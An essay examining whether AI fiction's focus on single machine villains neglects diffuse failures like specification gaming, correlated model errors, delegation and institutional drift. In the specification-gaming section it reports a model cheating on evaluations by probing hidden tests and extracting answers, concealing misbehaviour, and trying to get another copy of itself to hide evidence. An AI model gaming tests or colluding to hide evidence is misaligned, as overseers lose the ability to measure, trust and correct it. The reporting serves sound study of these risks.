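# Villain-centred fiction and the neglect of diffuse or mundane AI failure

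## What is the charge against villain stories?

In a villain-centred story about artificial intelligence (AI), the harm comes from a single identifiable mind that intends it. Familiar examples are HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and Skynet, the military network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Some AI researchers and science fiction scholars object to how much room such stories take up. They expect much of the trouble from AI to have duller causes, such as badly chosen targets, work handed to machines one task at a time, many systems making the same mistake, and organisations gradually losing their safety habits. None of these requires a machine that intends harm, and the critics worry that audiences raised on villain stories will not recognise them.

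*What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019) is a post on the forum LessWrong by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend). It begins with "the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe", in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Christiano thought that failure would probably not look like this, and sketched a slower loss of human control instead. His objection to the stereotype is narrower than this suggests, because half of the post concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves, and he conceded in the comments that this half "really is more like Terminator".

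Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, makes a similar complaint in *Terminator won't save us*, a blog post for the Berlin internet research institute HIIG. She argues that science fiction is a poor guide to technology because its dramas are about people. *Terminator* is about the longing for a saviour, *Ex Machina* about emancipation, and *Battlestar Galactica* about not knowing friend from foe. In such stories the AI has to be "almighty, magical or mystical", whereas the AI that firms and governments use translates, sorts job applications and helps to detect cancer. Her example of a harm that fictional robots distract from is predictive policing in the United States, where software trained on past police data sends officers back to the same, mostly Black, citizens.

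Hermann made the argument at greater length in a 2021 *AI & Society* article, *Artificial intelligence in fiction: between narratives and metaphors*. She wrote that drama for a human audience calls for human-like, autonomous machines, and that anyone who takes those machines literally will overlook how governments and corporations use AI to score, nudge, discriminate against and watch people.

Christiano and Hermann both object to villain stories, but they disagree about which dangers those stories hide. Christiano fears that humanity will gradually lose control of its future. Hermann is concerned with discrimination and surveillance now. In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, Hermann (2024) called it a matter of debate whether warnings of human extinction themselves distract from privacy, copyright and working conditions. In her view, a film that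 taught its audience to fear the slow loss of control Christiano describes might still draw attention to the wrong problem.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who make this complaint usually make three claims at once, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

One claim is that single machine villains numerically dominate fiction about AI. Testing this requires a count of films and novels, with stated rules for which works to include and what makes a character a villain. A list of famous examples isn't enough, because films about something like a faulty credit model may be less memorable than films about Skynet rather than less common.

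The charge also includes a claim that something in the way stories work, beyond habit and commercial pressure, pushes writers towards a villain. Comparing subjects and media can help test this. If writers also use villains in stories about climate change or bureaucracy, which need no robots, the cause probably lies in storytelling. If novelists manage without a villain and film-makers do not, the cause may be the two-hour format.

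The claim that would matter to a regulator is that villain stories make other risks harder for audiences to see. It is also the hardest to show, because it needs measurements of what viewers believe, and it could be false even if the other two claims are true. People may think about killer robots and biased hiring software separately, or a film about killer robots may make them more willing to hear about biased hiring software. Hermann's own evidence in the HIIG post is an anecdote. Aya Jaff, an entrepreneur and programmer who works with machine learning, told a panel that people at first imagine she builds Hollywood-style robots that might take over the world. This shows what people first think of when someone says "AI", but not whether they would dismiss concerns about predictive policing.

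Hermann also gives a reason to doubt that the villain hides anything. In her 2024 essay, she reads Skynet and the machine ruler of the *Matrix* films as metaphors for oppressive systems in which opposition is impossible. She notes that the 2020 television version of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* replaced the novel's human world government with an AI called Indra, and she guesses that a new film of Franz Kafka's *The Trial* would do the same to the court that torments Josef K. This is personification, which means presenting a process, an institution or a program as a character with intentions. On her reading, a machine villain can represent an unaccountable institution, though it is an open question whether viewers see the institution or just the machine.

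### Four failures without a villain

The critics' alternative is easier to judge with real cases in hand.

*Specification gaming* is behaviour that meets the literal objective a designer set but defeats its purpose. It happens because designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they reward a measurable proxy. In the textbook case, described in 2016 by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, a program learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by trial and error. The aim of the game is to finish the course quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the way. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round, yet the program scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

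Ten years later the same problem makes it hard to measure what AI systems can do. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on a set of software tasks. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol kept finding ways around the tasks. In one it put exploits in its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR counts behaviour as cheating if it raises the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same test setup.

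The result then depends on how METR scores cheating. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule, the time horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. If it counts as success, the time horizon is more than 270 hours. If METR excludes the affected attempts, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. The choice of scoring rule therefore changes the estimate by a factor of more than twenty, on a test meant to show how capable the model is.

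Specification gaming also looks less innocent in GPT-5.6 Sol than it did in the boat. METR noted that the model had concealed misbehaviour, and that the incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence. This is closer to the AI that screenwriters imagined. METR was somewhat reassured that the misconduct was so overt, since a developer that catches this much would probably catch worse, but it added that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection.

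*Accumulated delegation* happens when people hand decisions to machines in many small steps, none of which looks like giving up control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its own codebase as of May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its programming tool Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. At first Claude suggested code that engineers copied and pasted. During 2025 it began to run code itself, and in 2026 it began to work for longer stretches on its own. Each step was a convenience, and it would be hard to name the day on which anyone handed anything over.

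Those figures come from the company, and they describe the process but don't show any harm from it. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reported that engineers still direct and review the work. Still, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this number almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but volume is what matters for delegation. A reviewer with eight times as much code to read may not know it as well as the person who used to write it, and a company can reach that point without ever deciding how closely anyone should read the code.

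*Correlated failure* means many systems failing together because they share a model, a supplier, a data set or a rule. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 5% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same creditworthy applicant is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10 trillion, but if all ten use the same model, the chance is 5%.

Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor who looked at any one lender would see no difference. Good applicants who try all ten still average half a wrongful refusal each, but the errors are distributed differently. With independent lenders, about 40% of good applicants are wrongly refused at least once, and they can go to another lender. With a shared model, 95% of good applicants are never wrongly refused, and the other 5% are refused by all ten lenders.

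Real lenders read the same credit files but need not all buy the same model, so ten firms would fall somewhere between full independence and identical decisions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often language models, the systems behind chatbots, make the same mistakes. The researchers compared pairs drawn from 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, counting only the questions that both models got wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would match a third of the time, but the models' errors matched 60% of the time. In a second data set, with 349 models, errors matched 42% of the time, against an expected 13%.

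The random baseline is too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores this. Their more troubling result, which does not depend on the baseline, is that accurate models matched each other's mistakes more often than weak ones did, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A firm that switches supplier for diversity may get less of it than expected, and less still as the models improve.

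Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which up to twenty firms fill the same post and each interviews the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none, though some of those were no doubt poor candidates. In a further simulation, each firm could hire only one person and each person could take only one job. There, a single shared model gave the successful applicants the employers they liked best, because the favoured few held several offers and could choose. Sameness among models can therefore help the applicants whom the shared model ranks highly.

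Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested a situation closer to that of the ten lenders. They used ten models from ten providers, each in a base and a post-trained version. A base model has learned only to predict text, while a post-trained model has been tuned further by its developer to respond usefully. Each model chose repeatedly between two invented job applicants. An applicant counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked the rival more than half the time. The base models systemically excluded 5.6% of applicants, and the post-trained models 17.3%.

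Most of that increase came from the post-trained models agreeing about qualifications, which is what an employer would want from them. Because the models also shared a bias, 20.1% of the older applicants ended up excluded, compared with 14.5% of the younger. The profiles were synthetic and the models small enough to run on a single chip, so these percentages are not estimates for a real labour market. But the mechanism needs no bad actor and hardly even a mistake. Ten developers each improved their own model's choices, and the combined effect was to triple the share of people whom almost none of the models would call. Bone and colleagues conclude that auditing models one at a time cannot catch this.

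*Institutional drift* is the slow slide of an organisation's practice away from its purpose or safety standards, without anyone deciding to abandon them. The standard account predates modern AI. It is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, about the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in a booster rocket after its rubber seals, the O-rings, failed in the cold. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. The design did not allow for such damage, but those shuttles had returned safely. Each time, engineers and managers studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and each judgement became the starting point for the next. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that people had followed procedure under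 production pressures they had come to take for granted, although she had expected to find managers breaking the rules to keep to a schedule.

### Accident, misuse and structure

When an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) highlights what investigators later found: the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The pressure behind the decision was much the same as in the drift that Vaughan described, though this is not a pure case of drift, because somebody did decide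 to disable the brake.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, both political scientists, used the crash to argue for a new category of AI risk, *structural risk*, which arises from incentives and the arrangement of many actors. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risk into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses a system unethically. They argued that both labels direct attention to the last link in the causal chain, the careless engineer or the malicious user. Their historical example of structural risk is the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped cause and widen the First World War, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

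A case counts as accident or misuse if the risk would have fallen sharply had one agent behaved differently, and as structural if the risk would have stayed about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. The CoastRunners boat is an accident by this test, because a better scoring rule would have fixed it. If ten lenders each sensibly buy the best credit model on the market, the problem is structural, because nine of them will still agree if the tenth buys something else.

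Villain stories assume that removing the villain ends the harm. In *2001*, the killing stops when the surviving astronaut disconnects HAL. At Uber, a manager could have replaced whoever switched off the brake, but the next engineer would have faced the same competitors and the same pressure to impress a new boss.

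## How common is the single machine villain?

Existing counts only weakly support the claim that machine villains dominate fiction about AI. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, searched the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) for films about robots and artificial intelligence and found 113. The management researchers wanted to study many films without deciding beforehand what the films were about, so they compiled 565 pages of synopses and sorted the text by its vocabulary.

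Their program, Alceste, reduces words to a root form (*is*, *are* and *were* all become *be*), cuts the text into short passages and groups the passages that use similar words. It produced six classes. Alceste doesn't interpret the classes, so the researchers named them based on their typical words and passages.

| Class | Share of classified text | Some typical words | Some typical films |
|---|---|---|---|
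| Antagonist | 27.07% | fire, door, shoot, gun | the *Terminator* series, *RoboCop* |
| Support | 22.11% | ship, rebel, battle, imperial | the *Star Wars* series |
| Relationship | 16.81% | human, created, artificial, future | *Blade Runner*, *Ghost in the Shell* |
| Production | 13.95% | tell, know, must, need | *Interstellar*, *Sunshine* |
| Rule | 11.78% | says, ask, answer, phone | the *Matrix* trilogy, *Eagle Eye* |
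| Institution | 8.28% | computer, soviet, president, military | *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, *WarGames*, *2001* |

At face value, the hostile machine is the largest category, though well short of a majority, and the helpful machine is nearly as common. Rule and institution, the two categories in which AI is part of how a society runs, together make up 20%.

Peiro and colleagues also mapped the classes using correspondence analysis, which places classes with similar vocabulary close together. They interpreted one axis as running from the individual to the system, and the other from AI that benefits humanity to AI that harms it. This gave them four pictures of AI: an individual that helps people ("support"), an individual that threatens them ("antagonist"), a system that helps them ("generated") and a system that threatens them ("institutional"). In these terms, the critics complain that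 film-makers make too many "antagonist" films and too few "institutional" ones.

The axis between individual and system accounts for 32% of the variation in the synopses' vocabulary, and the axis between help and harm accounts for 26%. If the researchers labelled the axes correctly, the synopses vary slightly more in whether they present AI as a character or a system than in whether they present it as helpful or harmful.

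### What the film percentages measure

The percentages are shares of synopsis text, not of films. Passages from one synopsis can fall into several classes, as those from *Blade Runner* do in the relationship and production classes. Longer synopses count for more, as do series with many films, such as *Star Wars*, with ten of the 113 films, and *Terminator*, with six. Alceste also left 27% of the text unclassified, so the antagonist class makes up only about 20% of all the text.

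The typical words in each class don't fully justify its name. Those of the antagonist class describe a gunfight, regardless of who is shooting. In one of its passages, from *RoboCop*, the gangster Boddicker exchanges fire with Murphy, a policeman who is still fully human at that point in the film. In another, from *Terminator 2*, the Terminator pushes the boy John to safety and shoots at the machine that is hunting him. In a third, from *Alien 3*, Ripley pours cold water over the monster, which isn't a machine. The support class has the same weakness, since its passages are mostly about space battles that may or may not include a droid.

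Meanwhile, the classes about systems are full of individual machines. The institution class includes *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which the United States entrusts its nuclear defence to a supercomputer that then seizes power. It also includes *2001*, through a passage in which HAL wishes an astronaut a happy birthday and beats him at chess, and even Skynet, through a passage from *Terminator 3* in which an officer's superiors order him to switch it on. The same villain therefore falls under institution when the synopsis mentions military networks and under antagonist when the robots it sends out open fire.

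The *Matrix* films, which dominate the rule class, are a similar case. Peiro and colleagues interpret the Matrix as a bureaucracy in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, an order whose legitimacy comes from enacted rules. Hermann's reading is close to this. But the system has an Architect who explains it and an Agent Smith who fights for it, and a viewer could follow the whole plot without thinking about bureaucracy.

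So part of the 27% for antagonist doesn't involve machine villains, and part of the 20% for rule and institution does. I can't tell from the figures whether the total should be higher or lower.

The choice of films also introduces bias. The search would probably miss a film about a damaging computer system that nobody in the story calls a robot or an AI, which is the kind of film the critics want more of. Yet the list includes *The Imitation Game*, a drama about wartime codebreaking, and *Edward Scissorhands*. Peiro and colleagues ran their analysis in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, so it leaves out films that respond to the AI people now use.

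### A sample chosen for variety

Novels might treat AI differently from films. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) collected 115 fictional AIs with help from six critics and one writer from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan. Of these, 93 first appeared in novels and only seven in films. Experts scored each AI from 0 to 1 on traits such as friendliness, consciousness, language, network connection and human shape, and the researchers grouped those with similar scores.

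Osawa and colleagues found four types of fictional AI. The largest is the human type, with 46 members, which resemble people in body and mind, like Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy. Another 26 are "buddies", conscious helpers in the form of a vehicle or other tool, such as HAL. Osawa and colleagues note that buddies sometimes run out of control because the orders humans give them conflict. The 25 infrastructure AIs are highly networked and mostly manage facilities. They include Skynet and Wintermute, the scheming AI of William Gibson's *Neuromancer*. The other 18 are the machine type, which does one job and has almost no language or consciousness.

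Infrastructure AIs score 0.82 for friendliness, close to the human type's 0.84 and above the buddies' 0.56 and the machines' 0.58. Scores vary widely within each type, and Osawa and colleagues marked none of these differences as statistically significant. Still, the average over all 115 AIs works out at about 0.73, so the sample is unlikely to be mostly villains.

A friendly AI can do harm, however. Lacia, from the novel *Beatless* by Satoshi Hase, who also co-wrote the study, is one of the infrastructure cases. In the story, AI monitors and predicts what people do, and humanlike machines steer them through social cues, including gender. Lacia's kind of influence works better if people like her.

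The average also can't be applied to fiction in general, because the specialists chose the AIs for variety. They looked for influential or unusual examples and, where several AIs were alike, kept only the original. If fifty novelists had copied Skynet, the specialists would have left out all fifty copies. This is a sensible way to map the range of AIs writers have imagined, but measuring the villain's dominance would require counting the copies too.

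A sample like this is better at showing what remains rare even when specialists look for unusual cases, and AIs that act as a crowd are rare in it. The average crowd score is 0.01 for the human type, 0.11 for buddies, 0.16 for infrastructure and 0.28 for machines. Osawa and colleagues also found that acting as a crowd lowered an AI's score on a scale they call humanity, which measures familiarity with human society, and did not raise its apparent intelligence. They remark that people find it difficult to imagine an intelligence made up of many simpler ones.

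That remark is a conjecture, since the study measured characters and didn't test how readers respond. If it is right, correlated failure should be even harder to put into a story, because the systems involved don't form a collective intelligence.

The infrastructure AIs are usually portrayed as having minds. They average 0.95 for language and 0.81 for consciousness, against 0.85 for consciousness in the human type. They date back to at least 1970, when Shin'ichi Hoshi published *Voice Net*, about an AI in a telephone network. In the study's table they are the largest type from 1996 onwards, with 11 of 29 AIs. However, the accompanying text gives 37 works for roughly the same period, so the breakdown by date should be read with some caution. Fiction has apparently moved towards AI as infrastructure while still giving it a mind.

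The machine type is closest to the failures the critics have in mind. Osawa and colleagues describe these AIs as automated devices for particular problems, whose inflexibility often damages human society. They make up about one in six of the sample, but the share in fiction at large could be higher or lower.

### Themes, countries and what scholars remember

Other surveys list themes without showing how common each one is. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, drew on 300 works, some of them non-fiction, and identified four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear:

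- much longer lives, and the loss of one's identity
- a life free of work, and becoming redundant
- the fulfilment of one's desires, and people ceasing to need one another
- power over others, and an AI uprising

Of the four fears, only the uprising requires a hostile machine. The fear of becoming redundant is much closer to accumulated delegation. But the four fears need not be equally common, so an uprising could still occur in most of the 300 works.

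Studies of film since then have been small or interpretive. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) takes its title from the themes in a book by N. Hammele on AI films from 1970 to 2020. In *Robots in movies* (2024), Oliveira and Yadollahi examined 34 popular films and franchises with social robots and concluded that film-makers tend to portray such robots in a very polarised way. *The Representation of Artificial Intelligence Characters in Cinema* (2026) compares four hand-picked films (*Blade Runner*, *The Matrix*, *Her* and *Ex Machina*), which are too few to estimate frequency.

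The answer may also depend on the country. Hammele's book covers only Western films, as SocietyByte points out, while 55 of the 115 AIs that Osawa and colleagues studied come from works first published in Japan and 52 from American works. The researchers warn that their results may reflect a Japanese background, which could be one reason the AIs in their sample are so friendly.

To compare countries properly, Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018), a blog series based on a survey of AI films and television shows going back to 1927, needed figures for each country's total film output. The best source, a UNESCO database, covered only 1995 to 2015 and left out television. Dropping the earlier shows to match it would have removed two-thirds of the survey.

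The single villain is much more prominent in scholars' recollections than in the counts. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics who work on AI and its future, from computer scientists to literary scholars. When discussing science fiction, the interviewees cited *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL. They described the dominant stories as polarised between threat and naive faith in technological solutions, and they wanted more stories about everyday uses of AI.

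Chubb and colleagues say they studied only what people who work on the subject believe about the narratives, not the narratives themselves. They add that the interviewees treated the dominant narratives as already known, partly because of how the interview was set up.

The interviews also support the charge less than the mentions of *The Terminator* suggest. Half of what the interviewees meant by "polarised" was excessive optimism, which has no villain. They also listed surveillance and the power of large technology companies as common stories, in which people are to blame. One interviewee described HAL's conduct as "an error of specification", so two researchers coding *2001* might disagree about whether it has a villain.

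A proper test would draw a random sample of works from a list that did not depend on the words "robot" or "AI". For each work, coders would record whether a machine or program does harm, whether one mind is responsible, and whether that mind intends the harm. Neither Peiro and colleagues nor Osawa and colleagues recorded who causes the harm in each work.

Their results suggest that the villain's main rival in fiction may be the friendly machine, rather than the mundane failure critics contrast it with. In Peiro's films, the class closest in size to the antagonist is the helper, and the largest group in Osawa's sample is human-type AIs, which are mostly friendly. One of Chubb's interviewees named two main Hollywood stories, the machine uprising and the Pinocchio story of a mechanical being that wants to become human, and, like Hermann, thought both "much more about people than they are about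 AI". Film-makers who tire of killer robots can therefore turn to lovable ones and still neglect failures such as a biased hiring model.

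## Why do stories turn systemic harm into someone's plan?

A hiring model that wrongly rejects older applicants gives a screenwriter little to dramatize. Nobody wants the outcome, and most of the people it hurts never learn why they didn't get an interview. The easy solution is to make the harm a deliberate plan by either the machine or the executive who bought it.

Writers might turn systemic harm into someone's plan because of how people perceive events, how they assign blame, what a story needs, or what its tellers would rather not discuss. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things. If the cause is perception or moral judgement, the pattern should appear in every medium and on every subject. If the cause is the craft of storytelling, a writer with sixty hours of television should find the pattern easier to avoid than one with two hours of film. If the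 cause is political, the pattern should depend on who is telling the story.

### Seeing characters in moving shapes

The classic evidence on perception comes from Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They made a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what happened. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 saw living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds. Nineteen wrote a connected story, and one of them called the large triangle "the villain".

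Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36, to treat the shapes as people, and asked what kind of person each one was. Thirty-five of them described the large triangle with words such as "quarrelsome", "bully" or "villain". Yet only 11 explained the triangles' fight by the large one's character alone, and half the group thought two men were fighting over a woman. Explaining the fight by the situation did not stop viewers from also seeing a villain, since even those who wrote that the other two shapes had provoked the large triangle usually called it an aggressive bully. They had some reason to, because the film shows it hitting the small triangle until the small one stops moving.

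A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but they no longer agreed about the story. One saw a man trapped in a cell that represented Fate, another a prisoner escaping his executioner, and another two parents quarrelling over a child. Viewers therefore find characters readily, but whom they see as the villain depends on how the film-maker arranges the events.

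Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film never treated the door as a character. They always saw the shapes pushing or pulling it, and Heider and Simmel suggest that this is because the door never moved on its own. Systemic harm is more like the door than the shapes. When ten lenders use the same credit model, there is no pursuer to watch, and the gradual, scattered harm that the literary scholar Rob Nixon calls slow violence may give a viewer nothing to watch at all. A film-maker who casts an actor as an algorithm supplies the missing figure, and the audience will probably see a plan in what it does. The experiment doesn't explain why the film-maker wanted a figure.

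The evidence is also narrower than its fame suggests. *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* has more than 3,000 citations, but *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* notes that many researchers kept using the original black-and-white film. Their results may partly reflect the particular fight it shows.

### Turning a side effect into an intention

People also judge the same state of mind differently depending on whether the result is good or bad. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about a company chairman. In the first, a vice-president tells him that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and the environment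 suffers. Of the people who read this version, 82% said that he had harmed the environment intentionally. The second version replaced "harm" with "help", and only 23% of its readers said that he had helped the environment intentionally.

In both versions, the chairman knows what will happen and doesn't care. To check that the result wasn't limited to companies and pollution, Knobe gave 42 other people a story about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill. When his order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When it moved them out, 30% said he did so intentionally. Across the two experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise.

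These samples were small, but a larger project later replicated the effect. Many Labs 2, in which dozens of research groups repeated 28 psychology experiments in 2018, found a somewhat larger effect than the original study.

Knobe's finding matters for stories about badly specified goals. Ted Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) retells an example from Elon Musk, in which people give an AI the job of picking strawberries. It becomes so good at this that it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. The AI doesn't hate anyone, and human extinction is only a side effect. But if the AI foresees the deaths and doesn't care, it is in the same position as Knobe's chairman. An audience may well conclude that it killed people intentionally, and so read a story about a bad instruction as a story about a villain. However, Knobe asked only about human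 characters, and people may judge machines differently.

His stories also start with a single decision-maker who has been told what will happen. They show how people interpret indifference as intention, but not what people do when nobody is obviously responsible.

According to the theory of *dyadic morality*, people recognise wrongdoing by a template with two parts, a mind that intends harm and a mind that suffers it. When they see suffering without a culprit, they tend to supply one. A court in medieval France, for example, tried and hanged a pig found beside a dead child. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that strong belief in God is more common in American states with worse health, though poverty or local history could explain both. An experiment by Carey Morewedge is better evidence. People who received an unfair share of money in a game were more likely to see an intentional agent behind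 it.

Other psychologists dispute that all morality fits this template, since people also condemn disloyalty or disrespect that has no obvious victim. Explaining villain stories requires only the narrower claim that people who see suffering look for someone who intended it.

Even so, people don't always find a culprit, and blame weakens as the chain of causes gets longer. In one study, people judged a drug company less harshly for raising the price of an important medicine through an intermediate company than for raising it directly. An audience that watches harm pass through a supplier, a contractor and a piece of software may feel less angry. A writer who wants the audience to care therefore has a reason to shorten the chain to one villain directly harming one victim.

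### Psychological and sociological stories

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who writes about technology, puts more of the blame on storytellers. In her 2019 Scientific American essay, *The Real Reason Fans Hate the Last Season of Game of Thrones*, she argues that the fantasy series disappointed so many viewers because it changed from sociological to psychological storytelling. In a psychological story, the characters' inner lives explain what happens, whereas in a sociological story, institutions, incentives and norms influence the characters' choices and even what they want. Her test for sociological storytelling is whether viewers can imagine making the same choices as any character, including one who does evil.

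The early seasons of *Game of Thrones* could continue after the death of Ned Stark, the apparent hero, because the struggle for power didn't depend on him. In the last season, Daenerys Targaryen, who had set out to free slaves, burns a city that has already surrendered. Tufekci thought this could have been a convincing account of how power, and the weapons used to get it, corrupted a well-meaning ruler. But the writers presented it as a sudden impulse, with hints of hereditary madness, and so reduced a process that took seven seasons to her temperament.

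Her counterexample is *The Wire*, David Simon's television drama about Baltimore, in which each season focuses on an institution more than a person. The second season is about the decline of unionised dock work, the fourth about schools and the fifth about the press. By the end, younger characters have taken over older characters' roles, including those of the man who robs drug dealers and the homeless addict. The harm is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because replacing any one person changes very little.

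*The Wire* shows that writers can dramatise a system without personifying it, but not that they could do so in a feature film. The series had sixty episodes and a police drama's supply of murders and arrests, which a film about a shared credit model would lack. Although it has no mastermind, it still depends on characters who scheme constantly. Ted Chiang has said in an interview that personification makes a dramatic story easier to tell, and that stories about systems crushing people are harder to tell and less visceral.

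Tufekci's explanation of why fans turned against *Game of Thrones* is less secure than the distinction itself. She concedes that the last season also had plot holes and clumsy coincidences, and viewers may have minded those more. She also links storytelling to psychology, noting that people tend to blame a colleague's bad temper on character but their own on a bad night's sleep, which psychologists call the *fundamental attribution error*. Hollywood may have made a habit of explaining behaviour by character, as its audience already does.

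She complains in Scientific American that writers on technology have the same habit, dwelling on the personalities of founders such as Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. She doubts that replacing any of them would change much if their companies still faced the same incentives.

### The machine as a picture of the company

Fredric Jameson, a Marxist literary critic, traced conspiracy stories to the size of the economic system they try to depict. His 1988 essay *Cognitive Mapping* drew on the urban planner Kevin Lynch, who found that people feel lost in cities they can't picture as a whole. Jameson argued that the world economy has the same effect, because it determines much of what happens to people but nobody can see all of it. A conspiracy thriller supplies a picture by inventing a hidden group that connects everything. The picture is wrong but has the right scale, and Jameson called conspiracy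 "the poor person's cognitive mapping". In *Postmodernism* (1991) he added that such plots often use computer networks to represent the world system.

If Jameson is right, Skynet may be a crude first attempt to think about a system, rather than a distraction from one, as critics of villain stories usually complain. This is close to Hermann's view that machine rulers are metaphors for oppressive systems. But Jameson's reading fits almost any thriller with a large organisation in it, so it is hard to say what would count against it.

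Chiang and the novelist Charles Stross have a more specific system in mind, the corporation. Chiang wrote that the strawberry-picking AI does what every technology start-up would like to do, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has a monopoly. It is clever enough to conquer the world but doesn't consider whether its goal is a good idea. He thought corporations already lack this insight, because the market doesn't reward the people who run them for using it, though they are capable of it. He concluded that Silicon Valley had imagined "a devil in their own image".

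Chiang did not accuse the technology companies of inventing the danger to distract people. He pointed out that Zuckerberg would have gained from such a trick, yet was complacent about AI. But Chiang also personified corporations. He ended by asking them to wake up and recognise the consequences of their behaviour, although he had just explained why the people inside them had little incentive to do so.

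Stross made a similar comparison in the same month, at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. Boing Boing's summary of his talk (2017) describes corporations as "slow AIs", machines that people designed to pursue one kind of growth above every moral consideration. It reports that Stross thinks executives project their fear of their own companies onto computers. A reader who discussed the talk online disagreed, and thought Stross was using the history of corporations to predict how AI will develop. The reader's interpretation is more useful, because people can check a prediction against what AI systems do.

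In *Orga is not Mecha*, the literary scholar Teresa Heffernan (2024) makes the fullest charge of projection. She describes fear of superintelligent machines as an unconscious defence in which the industry, unable to acknowledge its responsibility for environmental and social damage, substitutes an autonomous machine for that responsibility. She traces the machine back to fiction. Stanley Kubrick consulted computer scientists when he made *2001*, and the film then influenced research in the field. By the 1980s, when he was working on *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, he was presenting AI as a dark fairy tale about a corporation.

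Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) is a reply to Chiang by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and the blog's author. Alexander agreed that corporations resemble a future AI, since both pursue a goal without caring about anything else people value, but he denied that this makes the AI imaginary. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but that doesn't make fusion power impossible. He also argued that anyone can make a charge of projection sound plausible, joking that Einstein may have imagined objects that suck in everything around them because famous physicists take money that should go to the humanities. Alexander disputed the history too, because the worry came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky before Silicon Valley took it up.

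Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and had no need to prove AI safe. That is a fair description of most of the essay. But Chiang also said that technologists' sincere fears needn't reflect a real threat, and he offers little of the evidence about machines that he would need to dismiss it. METR has since found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour, which is evidence about a machine, though it may also suggest something about the company that trained it.

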